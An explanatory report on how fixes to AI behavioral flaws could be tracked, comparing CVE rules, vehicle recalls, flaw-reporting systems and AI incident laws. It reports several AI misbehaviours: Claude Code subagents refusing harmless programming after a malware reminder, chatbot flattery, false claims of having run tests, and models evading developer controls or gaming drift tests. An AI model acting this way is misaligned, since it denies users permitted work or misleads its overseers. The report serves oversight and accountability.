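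Grok's weights may also have a flaw that none of the prompt edits fixed. Ian Bicking, a software developer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could fully explain the July posts, because small prompt changes don't push other models into racism and Nazism. xAI's experiments are good evidence that the lines it identified set off the behavior in Grok, but they don't show that Grok's weights were as resistant to such instructions as other models' weights. If Bicking is right, removing the lines didn't fix that weakness, and another careless prompt could set off similar behavior.

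### Refusals in Claude Code

In spring 2026, a GitHub report described a regression in Claude Code. In software, a regression is a fault that appears after a change in something that used to work. A reminder about malware, which the software added whenever the model read a file, was still causing *subagents* to refuse work. (A subagent is a helper that the main assistant assigns part of a job.)

A programmer who shared the report in the Hacker News thread *Regression* had the same problem with Claude Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic hosts. Each time Claude read a file, it received an instruction to check the file for malware. It found nothing wrong, but then took the instruction to mean that it must not write any code, and stopped. The checks took time, and the programmer's company had to pay for these sessions. The programmer believed that Anthropic had dealt with the problem once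 before, after an earlier Hacker News discussion, and asked it to do so again.

This is a behavioral flaw, because Anthropic surely didn't intend its programming assistant to refuse harmless programming. But the thread contains only users' accounts and no count of failed sessions. Another user told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and the model agreed and stopped checking those files. So the same instruction didn't always lead to a refusal, and a user who tried the assistant once or twice might have thought the flaw was gone.

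The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* list a fix that sounds related, for subagents that wrongly flagged files with a malware warning when running a different model from the main assistant. The entry doesn't cite a GitHub report, and it covers only cases where the two models differ. Because the notes are for Claude Code, a customer of the hosted service can't assume that the fix applies there.

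Anthropic gives better information about some ordinary bugs. On April 14, 2026, its Claude Code changelog listed a fix for pasting in the login prompt and called the bug a "regression in 2.1.105", a version released the day before. Readers can tell from that entry which version introduced the bug and how long it lasted. If the malware entry had included the same details and a link to the original report, users could have told whether the flaw had returned or whether Anthropic had fixed it only partly, or in only one of the two products.

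### Counting recurrences

A CVE number would help track whether a fix held, but the number of CVE records may not match the number of times a flaw recurred. Rule 4.2.8 of the CVE Program allows either a new number or the old one for the part of a flaw that an incomplete fix leaves, so a flaw that took three attempts to fix could have one record or three.

The program recommends that authorities explain how their numbers and fixes relate when this isn't clear, and they may do so in the record's description or references. With this explanation, a reader could reconstruct all three attempts, whichever numbering the authority chose. But a record that omits it can still comply with the rules.

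Rule 4.2.8 would be hard to apply to a chatbot, since most fixes to a model's behavior only make a flaw rarer. If a developer reduced false reports from 2% of replies to 0.5%, it could argue that the fix was complete because 0.5% was its target, or that the remaining cases were a new flaw. The rule also doesn't mention flaws that a developer fixes completely but later training brings back.

When a numbering authority isn't sure whether two problems can be fixed independently, rule 4.2.12 recommends giving them a single number. Developers often don't know why a model misbehaves until long after users complain, so a new behavioral flaw that resembled an old one would probably start under the old number. If the causes turned out to be different, as those of the two "MechaHitler" episodes did, the authority could split the record later.

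Without an identifying number, people have to match flaws by their descriptions. The goblin habit, which survived into a later model, was easy to match because goblins are distinctive. The gap in Copilot's audit log was harder. One researcher had disclosed it about a year before another company reported it, and the flaw may have lasted the whole time or returned after Microsoft fixed it.

The flattery that OpenAI reduced in GPT-6 in October 2026 could have been the flaw from GPT-4o returning, what remained of that flaw after an incomplete fix, or a new flaw with a different cause in training. To tell which, outsiders would need the rate of flattery in each major version between GPT-4o and GPT-6, measured with the same prompts and definition, and OpenAI's account of the cause each time.

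## Registers, recalls and laws that could put behavioral fixes on record

Outsiders can follow a behavioral flaw over time only if they know which versions had it, when the developer fixed it, whether it came back and what later tests found. When American car companies repair a dangerous flaw in driving software, they must publish the affected versions and describe the repair, and the government sometimes investigates whether it worked. AI registers and reporting laws provide much less of this information.

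### Tesla's software update of September 2021

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update over the internet. It helped Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed. About six weeks earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had begun investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles. Tesla hadn't filed a recall notice for the update, and on October 12 NHTSA (2021) wrote to the company about it.

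In US law, a car recall begins when the manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, and the repair can be a download. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, about the defect. NHTSA's letter applied this rule to software updates. If an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the company must also file a recall notice, so fixing such a defect silently is illegal even if the fix works.

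NHTSA asked Tesla for details that would be just as useful for a chatbot:

- the date, description and identifier of every release of the update
- the incidents that had prompted it
- which cars had received it, and why those cars
- whether it would have changed the timing or outcome of the crashes under investigation
- whether Tesla planned to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons

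Tesla had until November 1 to answer. If it didn't respond fully, it could face penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million. Answers to similar questions about GPT-4o would have shown which version OpenAI restored in April 2025.

NHTSA didn't conclude in its letter that the update had repaired a legal defect, and a company can always argue that it was improving an already safe system. But the agency's question became public, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) covered it the next day.

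### The Autopilot recall and its follow-up

Tesla filed a recall for Autopilot on December 12, 2023, 28 months after NHTSA began its investigation. Tesla's public filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), covers 2,031,220 vehicles. It describes the defect as a weakness in the controls meant to keep drivers attentive, which "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had found that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of confidence but did too little to ensure they were paying attention.

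The form lists the affected models, their production dates and the affected software, which is every version of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, before the repair. The first cars would get the repair in version 2023.44.30 on or shortly after December 12. The form gives no version or date for the rest, and it leaves out the cause of the problem.

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and wrote that it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation. So a company can put a behavior on record while disputing that it is a flaw, which might also suit an AI developer worried about making an admission. The form's chronology includes the investigation and later meetings, but not the September 2021 update.

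Tesla reports every quarter how many of the recalled cars have received the repair. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the total had reached 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. These figures don't show whether the repair worked.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate, for Recall 23V838. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of repaired cars and the agency's preliminary tests, and its summary table lists 20 crashes of the types that had led to the recall. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

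NHTSA had also noticed that Tesla had sent out other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same concerns, and it planned to consider why Tesla hadn't included them. It had asked a similar question in 2021. Two years of investigation and a formal recall had not stopped Tesla from making related changes without a recall notice, but NHTSA was watching and could demand an explanation.

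### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis resemble a hosted chatbot more closely, because Waymo owns every car and can update the software without its passengers doing anything. In fall 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and made it move off. Like GPT-4o's flattery, the flaw came from an update that interacted badly with something already in the system.

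Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove past a bus. Its engineers found the flaw in October. On October 30 the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its release schedule, and all the affected cars had it by November 17. On December 2 Waymo decided to conduct a recall, and it filed the form on December 10, more than three weeks after the last car had received the fix.

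| Field | Tesla's Autopilot, 2023 | Waymo and school buses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,031,220 | 3,067 |
| Affected software | Every version of Autosteer before the repair | Releases from August 20 up to, but not including, November 5, 2025 |
| First known case | None given | September 22, 2025 |
| Cause | None given | A change in how the software predicted others' behavior |
| Fixed version | 2023.44.30 for the first cars | Release of November 5, 2025 |
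| Date of the fix | From about December 12, 2023 | November 5–17, 2025 |
| Known cases | 9 warranty claims, possibly related | 12 traffic citations, no collisions |
| Later check | NHTSA query, April 2024 | NHTSA query, November 2026 |

Waymo's form is more complete than any of the developers' accounts of GPT-4o, Claude Code or Copilot. Waymo filed it even though nobody had to install anything, nobody had been hurt and the fix was already in place. Microsoft said it didn't assign a CVE identifier to the gap in Copilot's audit log because nobody had to install anything. Under the recall rules, that reason excused Waymo only from sending letters to owners.

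The record also let others check Waymo's fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed its cars were by then better than human drivers in this situation.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations NHTSA was reviewing had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA intends to find out what caused them. The repair may not have corrected the original flaw, or the cars may be passing school buses for a new reason. Because the fix date was published, NHTSA and everyone else could tell which violations happened before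 the repair and which happened after it.

Recall forms can also distinguish a stopgap from a lasting repair. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that all the affected cars had received an "interim remedy". OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt during the rollback was also an interim remedy, but there is no public form where OpenAI could have recorded it as one.

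### What would and wouldn't carry over to chatbots

Recalls depend on a legal standard for defects, a duty to report them, and a regulator with the data and power to check that manufacturers comply. Each of these has limits, even for cars.

The standard leaves out minor flaws. In April 2026, NHTSA ended an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency knew of about 100 crashes, mostly at low speed and none causing injuries or deaths. A similar standard for chatbots would leave out mentions of goblins and most flattery.

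Mandatory reports can also arrive late. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla it was auditing the company's compliance because many of its reports concerned crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. If an AI developer reported a flaw that late, a regulator might not learn of it until the developer had replaced the model.

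The standard for what counts as a defect would be the hardest part of the recall system to apply to chatbots. Traffic law already prohibited passing a stopped school bus, so Waymo and NHTSA didn't have to debate whether the behavior was wrong. No law specifies how often a chatbot may agree with a bad idea. A regulator could define the worst cases, such as encouraging someone to stop taking essential medication, but for ordinary flattery it would have to choose a threshold and a test.

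A regulator would have less evidence about a chatbot's flaws than about a car's. A crash has a time and a place and often leaves a damaged car and a police report, whereas a harmful conversation is private, and the harm may come weeks later and have several causes. The developer has the conversations, but searching them for harm raises privacy problems that counting school bus violations doesn't. To compare a repaired chatbot with the flawed version, a regulator would also need the developer to have kept the old weights and system prompt.

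An AI developer could easily copy the form. It knows when it released a version, changed a prompt or finished a rollback, and it could publish those dates without settling whether the behavior was a defect, as Tesla did.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues designed their reporting process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for cases where people disagree about whether a model has a flaw. It has four main parts. The developer publishes an extended *model card*, which describes the model's purpose and limits. If many people begin using the model in a way the developer hadn't foreseen, the scope expands to include that use. An automated system helps reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel decides disputes.

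Suppose a developer describes its chatbot as a writing aid, but millions of people ask it for emotional support. Under the original model card, the developer could reject a report that the chatbot encourages delusions, on the grounds that emotional support was never part of its purpose. Cattell and colleagues would let the scope grow to include that use, and the panel could then decide whether the evidence showed a flaw. This would also make it harder for a developer to dismiss a report by citing statistics that outsiders can't see.

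Organizers tried a version of the process at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference. Longpre and colleagues report that participants received model cards that stated intent and scope, submitted statistically supported reports through a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that people can judge such reports in an organized way. But a conference is much easier to manage than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and the developer of a deployed model has more to lose.

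The process would help most early in a flaw's history. Cattell and colleagues also propose Common Flaws and Exposures, a public list modeled on the CVE list. It could give a returning flaw a name that people recognize. The automated tests could serve as a check if someone reran them after the repair. For a hosted model, however, the developer would still have to identify the fixed version and give the date.

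### Public databases and FLARE-AI

Two public databases already collect flaws that don't fit the CVE system. The AI Vulnerability Database takes user reports of security, ethics or performance problems in any company's models. The AI Incident Database gathers cases that have appeared in the news, so, like developers' postmortems, it is biased toward flaws that the public noticed.

Both databases publish entries without the developer's permission, an important advantage over a developer's own reporting form. Of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, 9 have some route to public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organizations. But initial disclosure doesn't ensure that anyone updates the report later.

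The survey compares the systems by 29 kinds of information that a form might request, from the severity of the flaw to the industry it affects. One is the steps that someone has taken or recommends to reduce or remedy the problem. The list doesn't include the fixed version, the date of the fix, a recurrence or the result of a later test. These omissions make sense for forms that people fill in when they discover a flaw, usually before it has been repaired, but they mean that readers would learn little about the repair even from a complete form.

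Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that lets researchers send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases. Without it, a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in several forms. With FLARE-AI, researchers answer as few as six required questions, or up to 30 if they want to give more detail. The report is in a standard format that software can read.

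A sample report describes an attack that extracted part of a model's weights. The report gives the attack's severity, steps to reproduce it, the evidence and the researcher's disclosure plans, but has no field for whether the developer has fixed the flaw. It also doesn't identify the exact version affected, because it lists "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name OpenAI used for several snapshots.

FLARE-AI can convert reports into a format for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that includes a remediation status, such as "investigating" or "remediated". Organizations that receive reports can also send status updates to the reporter and to coordinators. Neither feature creates a public history of the repair, because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

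Longpre and colleagues have good reasons for that choice. A central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and their approach lets researchers control who sees their reports. The public databases that receive copies would be a better place for a repair history. They could add optional fields for the fixed version, the date of the fix and any later test, and let people update entries. A researcher might be able to supply the test result, but usually only the developer knows the version and exact date, and the developer has no duty to provide them.

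### Three triggers for disclosure

Registers mostly wait for someone to report a flaw. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would instead apply when a developer changes a deployed system, whether or not anyone has complained:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
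| Drift | A large enough change in the model's responses to many standard prompts | Update the system's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or certain other parts around the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative. They don't settle how large a change in scores or responses should count, because that depends on which behaviors matter and how much a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The smallest change that Kaplan's drift test could reliably detect varied so much by model and behavior that a single threshold would either cause false alarms or miss real changes.

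The component trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't require a measurement. It would have covered several changes that developers announced late. OpenAI changed the computing budget when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, so it would have had to log the change within the reporting period. The trigger would also have covered OpenAI's instruction about goblins and the line Anthropic added to Claude Code to shorten its answers.

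However, the component trigger applies only to parts around the model. If a developer corrected a flaw through further training, it would have to disclose the change only if it set off the capability or drift trigger. A fix for an uncommon flaw, such as false reports about software tests, might have no visible effect on a general set of prompts, so repairs made through training, the most lasting kind, could be the easiest to leave unrecorded.

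A log of changes might also omit the reason for them. The entry "system prompt changed, April 27" gives the date of a change but not that it was meant to correct flattery. To put a fix on record, the developer would also need to state which behavior it meant to correct and which versions had the flaw. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal makes silent updates harder, but a developer could comply with it without disclosing the purpose of a fix.

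Developers could also learn to pass the tests. If everyone knows which prompts the drift trigger uses, a developer can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model changes elsewhere. It might even do this unintentionally, by choosing the versions that score well. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving approved outsiders access to secret ones, but they expect these measures to only reduce the problem. The public also can't repeat a secret test to see whether a repair held.

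Outsiders also need permission to test. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause against building competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall cite reports from the time that benchmarking was among the concerns. They recommend a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance, which would make independent tests of a fix depend less on the developer's goodwill. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer.

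### Incident laws in the EU, California and New York

A law could require AI developers to report fixes, as recall rules require of carmakers. AI laws passed so far focus on serious harm, and most of the reports they require go to governments.

The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems in high-risk uses.

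Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, incident reports should include the start and end dates, the model involved and an analysis of the cause. Security advisories have similar fields, but these reports go to regulators rather than the public. Ordinary flattery by a chatbot wouldn't have to be reported, but flattery that contributed to a serious mental health crisis might, if the developer knew about it and could establish the connection.

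EU rules also require developers to keep documentation of their models up to date. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules don't clearly define terms such as "material" or "substantial" change. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. Editing a system prompt uses almost no computing power but can change how a chatbot treats every user.

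California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
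- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Of the four items, the one on deception comes closest to covering a behavioral flaw, but its conditions are narrow. A coding assistant that falsely tells a customer it has run tests isn't evading its developer's controls and doesn't normally raise the risk of a catastrophe. Flattery doesn't fit any of the four items.

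Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state is to publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, so readers won't be able to look up a particular model, its affected versions or the date of a fix.

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report could put a fix on record if the developer delivered the fix in a new model and chose to describe it. The law doesn't require a list of corrected flaws, and a small prompt edit probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

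New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, less time than California allows, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. These duties are scheduled to begin in January 2027. Like California's law, the act is aimed at severe risks rather than everyday misbehavior.

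High thresholds keep officials from reading thousands of complaints about chatbots, but they work poorly for sycophancy. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted noted that sycophancy can seem minor for one person yet become severe across a society. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask people filing reports to rate the harm to individuals and to society separately. A law could similarly require a public notice when a developer corrects a mild flaw that reached a very large number of people.

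Britain has proposed an international agreement that might put some behavioral fixes on record. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for countries to keep AI under human control. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include disclosure of risks and incidents and independent checks. Whether it would cover behavioral fixes depends on how negotiators define an incident and whether developers would have to inform the public or only governments.
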